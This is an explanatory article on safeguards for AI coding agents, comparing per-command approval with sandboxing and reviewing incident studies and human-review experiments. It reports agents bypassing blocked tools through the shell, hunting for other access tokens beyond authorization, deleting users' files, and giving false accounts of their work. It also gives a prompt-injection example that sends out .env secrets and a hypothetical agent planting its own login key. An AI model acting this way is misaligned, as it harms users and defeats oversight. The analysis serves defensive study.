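# Approving each command or sandboxing it: safeguards for coding agents

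## How coding agents run commands and what goes wrong

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Anysphere's Cursor, is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on a computer. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and reads their output until it finishes or the user stops it. It works with the user's privileges, so it can delete, overwrite or send away anything the user could. Vendors limit this risk mainly by asking the user to approve each action before it runs, or by running the agent's commands in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, processes and network addresses a command can reach.

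### A deletion in September 2026

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows machine in 103 seconds. The project analyzed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went through without trouble. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project's files used for testing.

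The fullest account of what ran next comes from Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows directory entries that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the developer's live files. A careful clean-up script removes a junction without touching its target. By the developer's analysis, this script left the junctions in place, followed them and deleted the files they led to. The script's log lists 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the remaining 48,218 were live files. The script had finished by the time the agent reported that it had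 broken something.

The script also damaged the project's .git folder, where the version-control program Git keeps the history it would normally use to restore deleted files. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents of those files were gone. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository.

All of this rests on the developer's word. Antipov notes that there is no independent confirmation of how many files the developer lost, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* has "allegedly" in its headline and describes the Reddit post as deleted. The number of articles adds little evidence, because they all trace back to that post. InternetUA retells Fadilpašić's (2026) *'I broke something'*, a story for TechRadar's professional section, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent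 deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also credits TechRadar. The mechanism is ordinary, though, since people wrote clean-up scripts that followed links into the wrong folder long before coding agents existed.

### The agent loop

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the operating-systems conference SOSP, describes the cycle that these products share. The user starts the agent in a project directory, called the workspace, and types a request. A program called the harness passes the request to the language model, along with descriptions of the tools it may use. The model can only produce text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to, for example, run a shell command or replace a passage in a file. The harness checks the call against its rules and may show the user an approval prompt, which stops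 the agent until the user allows or refuses the action. If the call is allowed, the harness carries it out on the user's machine, under the user's account, and returns the result to the model as text. The model reads the result and writes the next tool call. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* likewise describes the harness as supplying the core loop and execution logic that underlie every version of Codex. Everything the agent does on the machine passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to check the agent's actions.

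The output of a tool call matters as much for safety as the call itself. Whatever the call returns, such as a web page, an error message or a comment in somebody else's code, becomes text that the model reads in the same stream as the user's request. An attacker who can write any of that text can plant instructions in it to try to redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

### Why a shell command reaches further than a file edit

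Harnesses give the model two kinds of tools for working with files. Built-in tools read, write and search files through the harness's own code, which can check exactly which file each operation affects and refuse a write outside the workspace. The shell tool passes a line of text to the operating system's command interpreter, which can start any program on the machine. The harness can check only that text. The programs change files without going through the harness, so the rules for the built-in tools don't apply to them.

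Zhong and colleagues found repeated user reports of agents using the shell to get around blocked tools. When a harness blocked the agent from reading a file through the built-in tool, the agent printed the same file with the shell command `cat`. When the harness blocked a write, the agent redirected a command's output into the file. A harness can filter the text of commands, but a filter against deletion would have to cover `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others. A worse problem is that a harmless-looking command can do almost anything. `python3 setup.py` is a routine way to install a package, and it runs whatever code is in that file. A build command can run a script from a dependency that the user has never opened, and the script can read the user's login keys.

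A mistake in a shell command can also do far more damage than one made with an editing tool that changes a single named file per call. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools on his website, reproduced the command Claude Code ran when it deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. This deletes each listed folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The first three names look like project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues read, an agent tried to remove a single file named "~", did not mark the character as a literal name, and also deleted the home directory. In another, a command with malformed quotation marks wiped a whole drive.

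The September script was dangerous partly because the mirror it ran on contained junctions. The same code would have been safe on a mirror without them, so someone reading the command and the code could not have foreseen the result without also knowing what was on the disk.

Agents need the shell because their built-in tools cover a fixed list of operations, which doesn't include running a project's tests, compiling it or installing a library. Some recent designs give the model a shell and little else.

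### Four causes of a dangerous action

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeager action, a step that helps with the task but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of such episodes, an agent hit an authentication error partway through its work and, without asking for permission, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Episodes like this are hard to catch because nothing in them is hostile, and they look like competent problem-solving carried a little too far.

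An honest mistake is a misjudgment of how much an action will affect. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a clear case in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. The September deletion was also an honest mistake, if the developer's account is right. Honest mistakes can overlap with overeager actions. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have been someone else's. The agent seems to have both mistaken the name and acted without authorization.

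Anthropic gives an example of prompt injection in which a file contains an instruction to post `.env` to a web address "for validation". Projects commonly keep passwords, keys or access tokens in `.env`, so an agent that follows the instruction sends them to whoever planted it.

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. A hypothetical example is an agent that adds its own login key to a server, unasked, so that it still has access after the session ends. Anthropic gave no such case from its log and wrote that "we don't currently see this in practice". It wrote this when the reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the statement doesn't cover later models such as Opus 5, the model in the home-directory case.

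Anthropic blocks the action whichever of the four causes is behind it. It tuned its reviewing model to overeager actions and honest mistakes because those were the ones for which it had examples from internal testing.

### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues call their work the first systematic study of how agents misuse files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most are GitHub issues (205), which users file to tell developers about faults. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of security flaws (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all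 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

They sorted the reports into 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). Their impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lack the relevant information.

Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%. Agents replaced source files with placeholder stubs, emptied files or overwrote real data with invented content. Deletion made up 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%).

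Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% (for instance, of personal data without a backup) and partial loss in 17% (typically of work the user had not yet committed to Git). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Some harm, such as leaking a password to an attacker, cannot be undone.

Agents could not be relied on to report the harm they caused. Where a report recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as though nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologized, and 11% gave false accounts, such as made-up test results or recovery steps that did not exist. The affected user noticed the harm at once in 83% of cases, found out later in 10%, and never knew in 8%.

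To identify the causes, the researchers reviewed all 290 reports again and assessed what the model, the harness and the user had each contributed. A report can count under more than one cause.

| Role | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails failed (147); policy too rigid (130) |
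| User | 105 | Approved everything automatically (80); approved on an uninformative prompt (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 roles per report. This fits the individual reports, in which a bad command usually depended on a gap in the harness and often on an inattentive or absent user as well. Among the wrong actions, 76 served a different goal from the user's (an agent deleted files that it should have archived), 50 went too far (an agent asked to find a file in the project searched the whole home directory), and 27 used a tool incorrectly. Models failed to follow some instructions because the harness had dropped them from the context when it condensed a long session, so a more obedient model would not help in those cases.

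Among the harness problems, 77 reports involve shell commands that got around rules for built-in tools, 52 involve filters that match a command's text but miss its effect, and 41 involve a sandbox poorly suited to the work. Fixed policies that were too loose let agents discard uncommitted work, while those that were too strict led users to switch the protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

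The counts, 218 for harnesses and 168 for models, don't establish that harnesses are more to blame. Seven in ten of the reports are GitHub issues, and people who file issues with a harness's makers naturally write about what the harness should have prevented. The researchers may also favor that explanation, since their own remedy, a file system called YoloFS, works on the harness side. The comparison with Anthropic's list is more informative. Only 21 of the 290 reports, about 7%, involve prompt injection. Far more involve misjudged goals and overstepped limits, which can occur without an attacker.

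These numbers don't show how likely an agent is to do harm in a given session. Estimating that would require the number of sessions or commands in which something could have gone wrong, and people don't report sessions that go well. Claude Code's 97 reports against 28 for GitHub's Copilot may reflect more users, longer unattended runs or a busier issue tracker. Selection probably skews the percentages too. Someone who undoes a bad edit with a single Git command has little reason to report it, so the 40% for permanent loss is likely too high for mishaps in general. Leaks may be underreported, because a stolen key leaves everything looking normal; the cases in which the user never found out reached the study through security researchers. In addition, 49 of the 207 reports are demonstrations of an attack, which show that it is possible but not how often it happens. The study is still good evidence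 of the ways in which agents do damage, up to March 2026.

### Two safeguards

When each action needs approval, the harness shows the user the command or edit and waits for an answer before executing it. To reduce the number of prompts, users can store allow rules, which let matching commands run without approval. A user can judge whether an action fits its purpose, because they know which job on the cluster is theirs and whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include the copies on the server. But they have to judge it from a line of text that often doesn't make its effects clear, and after enough prompts they pay less attention to each one, which is known as approval fatigue.

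A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a command, whatever the command's text or purpose, so nobody has to judge the command as it runs. Attempts to cross the boundary fail. The strictest common form is a disposable container, which the harness or the user creates from a stored image for one task, keeps free of secrets and destroys afterwards. The weakness is that the same limits apply to harmful and useful commands. Destructive commands can run freely inside the sandbox, and legitimate work that needs something outside it, such as a package download or a shared library, fails until someone adjusts the limits.

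Approval controls whether an action runs, and a sandbox limits what it can reach if it does. A sandbox that confined writes to the workspace would have stopped the stray `~/` on the Mac, even if no one had noticed it in the command. It would not have helped in most of the cases Zhong and colleagues collected, because in 58% of them the harm stayed inside the project, where the agent has to be able to write. In the September case, a sandbox could have saved the live files only if they were outside the area the script could access. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox was in any case not available on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's layer for running Linux programs.

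## How approval of each command works

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. After editing a file, the model writes a tool call to run the project's tests, with the command `npm test` and the description "Run the test suite". Whether the harness runs the command without the developer's approval depends on the permission mode, a setting that determines which actions need approval. In Manual mode, the built-in default until Anthropic began to replace it in August 2026, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

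### From the tool call to the answer

The harness first compares the command with its stored rules. Anthropic describes three types: a deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule skips the prompt. Claude Code tries deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow rule gets no priority over a broad one, so if a user denies `aws *`, meaning every command of Amazon's cloud tool, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, has no effect. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex reaches the same result by applying the strictest matching rule. Docker's *Permissions*, however, describes an agent that checks allow rules before ask rules, so a command that matches both runs without a prompt.

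A shell line can hold several commands. For example, `npm test && git push` runs the tests and, if they pass, publishes the user's commits to a server. Claude Code splits such a line and runs it without asking only if every command in it may run without approval. A deny rule that matches any part blocks the whole line. Claude Code also asks for approval whenever it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. Codex splits only simple lines. If a line contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats it as one command, so an allow rule for one of its parts doesn't apply.

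Claude Code also treats a fixed list of commands as read-only, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, and normally runs them without asking. `npm test` is not on the list. If no rule matches it either, the harness stops and shows the user the description, the command and four possible answers.

"Yes" runs the command once. The user can attach a comment, which the model receives after the command's output.

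Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" runs the command and saves an allow rule. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers `npm test` with any options after it. Claude Code normally writes the rule to a settings file at the root of the project's Git repository, and the rule applies to every later session there. (Permission to edit files ends with the session.) Codex saves its allow rules in the user's personal configuration, so a rule accepted in one project also applies in the others.

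The third answer, which doesn't appear on every prompt, approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, where a reviewer model decides whether to approve later commands. The last answer, "No", ends the agent's turn unless the user adds a comment, such as "run only the unit tests". In that case, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and keeps working.

### Approving a plan

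In Claude Code's plan mode, the user reviews a plan before the agent carries it out. According to Anthropic, the agent first reads files and runs commands to explore the project, normally without being able to edit the source, and then presents a written plan. The user can approve the plan, change it in a text editor or send the agent back to planning. Approval ends plan mode, and the user chooses at the same time whether to review each edit or continue in auto mode. The rules of the chosen mode, not the plan, then determine which commands run without a prompt.

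A plan gives the purpose of the work in ordinary language, so the user can catch a misunderstanding that no single command would reveal, such as an intention to rewrite a module the user wanted left alone. But the commands that will carry out the plan don't exist yet. In the September deletion, a plan with the step "rebuild the mirror" would have looked fine, because the developer wanted the mirror rebuilt and the harm came from the script.

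Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. That is probably part of the reason, but rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to refine it, and most single commands are harmless and should be approved. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much attention users pay.

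### What six harnesses ask about

Zhong and colleagues compared the rules of six harnesses in their September 2026 paper. The table below is based on that paper, but the rows for Claude Code and Codex also draw on the vendors' documentation from September to November 2026. The two columns on files cover only the built-in tools.

| Harness | Files in the project | Files outside it | Shell commands |
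|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks before writing | Asks | Runs a read-only set; asks about the rest unless an allow rule matches |
| Codex, "Ask for approval" mode | Allows | Asks | Runs routine commands in the workspace; asks before going beyond it or using the internet |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 default rules; users can add their own |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 default rules; users can add their own |
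| Cursor | Allows | Allows; users can add a best-effort blocklist | No default rules; users can add allow rules only |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 default rules; users can add rules, but not ask rules |

The harnesses differ most on access to files outside the project, which Cursor allows and Gemini CLI and Copilot refuse. The number of default shell rules is a poor measure of strictness, which depends on what the rules match and how the harness handles commands that match no rule.

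According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, since version 2.1.283. New users therefore see the behavior in the first row of the table only if they select Manual mode.

Codex has moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described its "untrusted" approval policy in May 2026. Under that policy, Codex ran only known-safe reading commands by itself and asked before any command that could change something. Version 0.149.0 removed the policy in August. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026), a post on a developer's website, reports that a session whose settings still name the policy now stops with an error. For the most cautious setup, it recommends a read-only sandbox with the "on-request" policy. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), on another developer's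 blog, explains that under "on-request" Codex asks only when the agent wants to do something its sandbox does not allow. Anyone who relied on "untrusted" to check commands inside the workspace has to write rules for the commands that matter.

An approval prompt now means different things in the two products. In Claude Code's Manual mode, it usually means the agent wants to do something other than read. OpenAI says the current "Ask for approval" mode lets Codex edit project files and run routine commands without asking, so a prompt there usually means the agent wants to leave the workspace or use the network. Codex users should see fewer prompts, but they get no chance to stop a bad command that stays inside the project.

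### The same command with two different effects

Approval prompts for file edits are usually informative because the tool call contains the change. But a prompt for a shell command may show little more than a name for what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two workspaces that differ in a single file.

In two workspaces, the user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. Make runs named lists of commands, such as `clean`, from a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace, `clean` deletes the folder `build/`, which the second `make` recreates. In the other, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. The approval prompt shows the same command in both cases.

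A careful reader could tell from this prompt that the agent wants to run Make twice, and that the second run will start only if the first succeeds. The command suits the request, since `clean` by convention removes files that the build can recreate. But the prompt doesn't show which folders this `clean` deletes. To find out, the reader would have to open the Makefile and examine any script or compiled program it calls. Few people are likely to do this for such a routine command. Even someone who did could miss a problem in the files on the disk, as with the junctions in the September case.

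Long commands also make approval difficult. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, which they had asked to replace one word in a file just outside the project. The prompt showed a generated script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, replaced the word with `sed -i` and then searched the file for the result. The prompt also included an option not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a general command for editing files in place, so a user who chose it would have approved much more than this edit.

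Knowing a command's effects is still not enough to decide whether to approve it. Wu and colleagues point out that deleting the same files may be necessary for one task and harmful in another. Their system, Caper, uses a model to compare a command's observed effects with the task. A user reading an ordinary approval prompt knows the task well but has to guess the effects.

### Why a rule for Python permits almost anything

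With an allow rule, the user makes this guess once for every later command that matches. How much the rule permits depends on the program. A rule for `git log *` covers the various ways of displaying a project's history. A rule for `python *` fixes only the first word of the command, and Python is an interpreter, a program that executes whatever code it receives. That code can delete files, start other programs or send data over the network, so the rule permits practically anything that the user's account can do. Rules for `node`, which runs JavaScript, have the same effect.

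The same problem affects tools designed to start other commands. Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run *`, which runs commands in a prepared development environment, also covers a command that deletes the current folder and its contents. Even the rule for `npm test *` is broader than it looks, because `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines at the time, and the rule still applies after the script changes.

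Claude Code limits some of these rules. For example, an allow rule for `find *` covers ordinary searches, but in Manual mode Claude Code still asks for approval before running forms of `find` that delete files or run other programs. Deny and ask rules have the same gaps as any other text filter. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the command's text.

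In Codex, an allow rule skips the prompt and lets the command run outside the sandbox. A user who allows every command that starts with `python` therefore gives up both safeguards for a very large class of commands.

### How far users have loosened approval

Many users have made this trade. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule by hand for Bash, its shell tool. It adds that 5% allow any shell command outright and "another 43%" have interpreter rules, which it calls essentially equivalent in practice. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a handwritten rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who writes a rule writes one that permits almost anything. In the second, just under a quarter of all users have such a rule. Both readings are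 bad for the safeguard, and Anthropic reports growth of roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. Someone who once saved a rule for `npm test` counts the same in this figure as someone who never sees a prompt. A clearer measure is the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in containers or virtual machines, the only places where Anthropic recommends the mode, but Anthropic gives no breakdown. Because this is a share of sessions, it doesn't mean that a quarter of users work this way.

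Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with a model reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. OpenAI had the same interest when it reported a similar pattern among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command that began with `python`, but gives no percentage. People who work at an AI company presumably know what Python can do, which suggests that users write these rules mainly because the prompts interrupt their work.

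Permissions also tend to stay loose once users have loosened them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, observe that each "always allow" click expands what an agent may do, with no principled mechanism for narrowing it again. In Claude Code, users can view and remove saved rules with the `/permissions` command, but they have to think to do so.

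### What approval assumes and what it does well

Approval protects users only if the prompt tells them enough to decide, they understand it, and the harness then runs exactly what they approved. As the `make clean` example shows, the prompt can give even an expert too little information. Trębacz and colleagues report that users also approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. Making the harness run exactly what it showed the user takes careful programming. For example, when one of Claude Code's file tools opens a file, the harness confirms that the path still leads to the location that the permission check approved. It also leaves out the "don't ask again" option when the prompt can't show everything the option would allow.

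The best argument for approval is that users know things about their intentions that they never wrote down. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to delete all `.tmp` files in a project. Whether this is safe depends on how the user works, and perhaps on whether one of the files holds the only copy of something. A sandbox that lets the agent write to the folder can't distinguish a safe deletion from a harmful one. A more capable model might not help either, because the information may not be anywhere the model can look.

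Wang and colleagues also argue from industry practice. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 production systems they examined used approval of individual actions, which they took as evidence that automated judgment could not yet replace it. This argument is weaker now, because OpenAI released its model reviewer that same month and Anthropic made its own the default in August. Their point about unstated intentions doesn't depend on what vendors release, and it still holds.

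Approval is also easy to start using. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists no isolation requirement for Manual mode, so Manual mode works even on Windows machines that can't run the built-in sandbox. Users can review commands from the very first one, without deciding in advance which folders and servers the agent will need.

Approval can also cover actions that don't take place on the user's machine. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code's permission rules apply to all of its tools, including those that fetch web pages or operate outside services, while its sandbox confines only shell commands and the programs they start. A limit on network addresses can keep a command from reaching a server, but once the command is allowed to connect, the limit doesn't distinguish reading a customer's record from deleting it. An approval prompt can show the user that difference.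 In Codex, calls to connected apps always require approval if the tool's description marks them as destructive, so this safeguard depends on the developer labeling the tool accurately. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

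## How often people stop a dangerous command

Approval stops a dangerous command only if the user notices it among the harmless ones and refuses it. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of dangerous actions they block, and their false-block rate is the share of harmless actions they block. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every harmless action.

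### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The most direct measurement for coding agents comes from the August 2026 post in which Anthropic made its model reviewer the default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

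Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the model allowed. It follows that tester and model both blocked 137 commands (937 minus 800, or 143 minus 6) and that neither blocked the remaining 110.

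| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The model alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added 0.6 percentage points.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the model allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16, in line with their own catch rate of 13.6%. The commands that got past the model were probably harder for people to recognize too, which weakens the case for using a person as a backstop. But these testers answered every prompt in the session. Someone who saw only the few cases a model was unsure about might read them more carefully.

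### Weaknesses of the test

As with its allow-rule statistics, Anthropic had an interest in a low figure for people. A gap of 800 commands to 6 is too wide to be due to chance, but the choice of commands and testers could have widened it. The post gives no examples of the commands and doesn't say whether they fitted the tester's task. It also says little about the testers, calling them "professional testers" in the text and developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

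The testers had nothing at stake because the files belonged to the study. Someone who recognized a destructive command might reasonably have let it run in an environment that existed only for the test. The testers also didn't know the project, but that matters less here than it would for `make clean`, because people should be able to recognize a clearly dangerous command without that knowledge.

Anthropic's post doesn't report how often the testers or the model refused harmless commands in this experiment, so the comparison covers only how often they stopped dangerous ones. Figures from ordinary use suggest that people rarely refuse harmless commands. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of approval prompts, so if nearly all prompts are harmless, users can't be refusing much more than 3% of the harmless ones.

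The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Even if tiredness explains the whole decline, it doesn't explain why about five in six testers approved the command early in the session. Fewer prompts per session might bring the rate back to 17%, which would still be poor.

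Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, replied the day after the post appeared. He accepted the main conclusion, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real", but pointed out that the model still let 11% of the commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He added no new data on how well people review commands.

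### Experts working on their own code

The study can't show how often an expert would stop a dangerous command in a codebase they know, with their own work at risk. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, its model reviewer was "arguably a regression". It had tested the reviewer on 52 overeager actions from its employees' real sessions. Some were in the set because an employee had refused them, so people do stop some dangerous actions at work. But the set doesn't give a catch rate for experts, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of these actions employees refused and how many it found only afterwards, and the set would miss any action that nobody noticed.

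Expertise may also help less than one would hope. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference a data-analysis task and a coding agent. At four points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favor. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Because neither option was wrong, the experiment doesn't measure whether the same people would approve a destructive command. It does show experts following an agent within their own field, often without mentioning its influence when they explained their choices.

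Direct evidence on developers at work is scarce. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) states that no earlier study had looked at how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests as they arise during development. A careful expert could well do much better than 13.6%, but that wouldn't show how many developers review that carefully, or for how much of the day.

### Two tests from outside the vendors

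Two smaller projects, both independent of any agent vendor, measured the same kind of decision, and people in both did much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7, such as buying travel insurance nobody had asked for, went beyond them.

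The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorized actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Thirty of them approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, a call many people would welcome. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the unauthorized actions. But 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read their recent bank transactions.

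For another 44 participants, Yan had a model screen the actions first. The model allowed eight necessary actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unauthorized ones. Participants blocked only 53.9% of the unauthorized actions, even though they had just ten prompts to answer. The groups are too small for the difference from 59.6% to mean much. Still, when a model passes its doubtful cases to a person, only the ones that person refuses are stopped.

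*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some of them blocked nearly everything, and only 21% caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Catching every threat was easier than it sounds because a run averaged only about ten decisions, three or four of them on threats. Another 7% of players approved every prompt.

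Players were best at stopping commands that looked destructive, such as `rm -rf /`, missing 11.7% of them. They missed 35% of commands that accessed things the task didn't need, such as one that printed the file holding a user's Amazon cloud keys. The threat they missed most was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Like `npm test`, this command runs a script from the project, and in the game the script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed the contents of the script. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent data out or ran hostile code.

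Players also blocked harmless commands that looked dangerous. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to delete old build files, 45% of the time, and a harmless change to the address the project downloads packages from 59% of the time. Many seem to have judged a command by how alarming its text looked.

| Test | Reviewers | Dangerous or unauthorized prompts | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
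| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | 34 people without a software background | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wauters | Game players, over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About two thirds | No overall figure; 43% to 59% for three harmless commands |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the people in them. The large gap is most likely due to how much danger the reviewers expected. The game warned players about threats in advance, and a player who has just seen three is looking for a fourth. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts, and nobody had told them to look for it. Real work is closer to Anthropic's setup, and Wauters also notes that threats like those in the game are rare in day-to-day work. The higher figures show what people can do when they are alert, and even then they let through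 a third or more of the dangerous or unauthorized actions.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and in August it reported 97%. It takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

The second point undermines the first. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the user's catch rate and *f* the user's false-block rate. Then

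approval rate = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *c*)

Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and that the user refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task. A user who catches every dangerous command would approve 97.0% of all prompts, and one who catches none would approve 97.1%. The approval rate hardly depends on how many dangerous commands users catch, so it can't show whether they review commands carefully.

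The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, the models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who refuse most often may have moved to other modes.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions, using a model to regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the model reviewer. Serious harm clearly does get past manual approval. But these percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random. People who approve by hand may do riskier work, or the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. The comparison also doesn't count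 the dangerous commands that users refused, so it doesn't measure what share of them users stop.

### What 203 developers report

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers how closely they look at what they approve. They recruited current users of coding agents in August and September 2026, first through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. Most of those they excluded were social-media responses completed in under 13 minutes, which they judged too fast to be careful. The remaining respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and 79% used Claude Code. The sample isn't representative of developers in general, and the researchers don't claim that it is.

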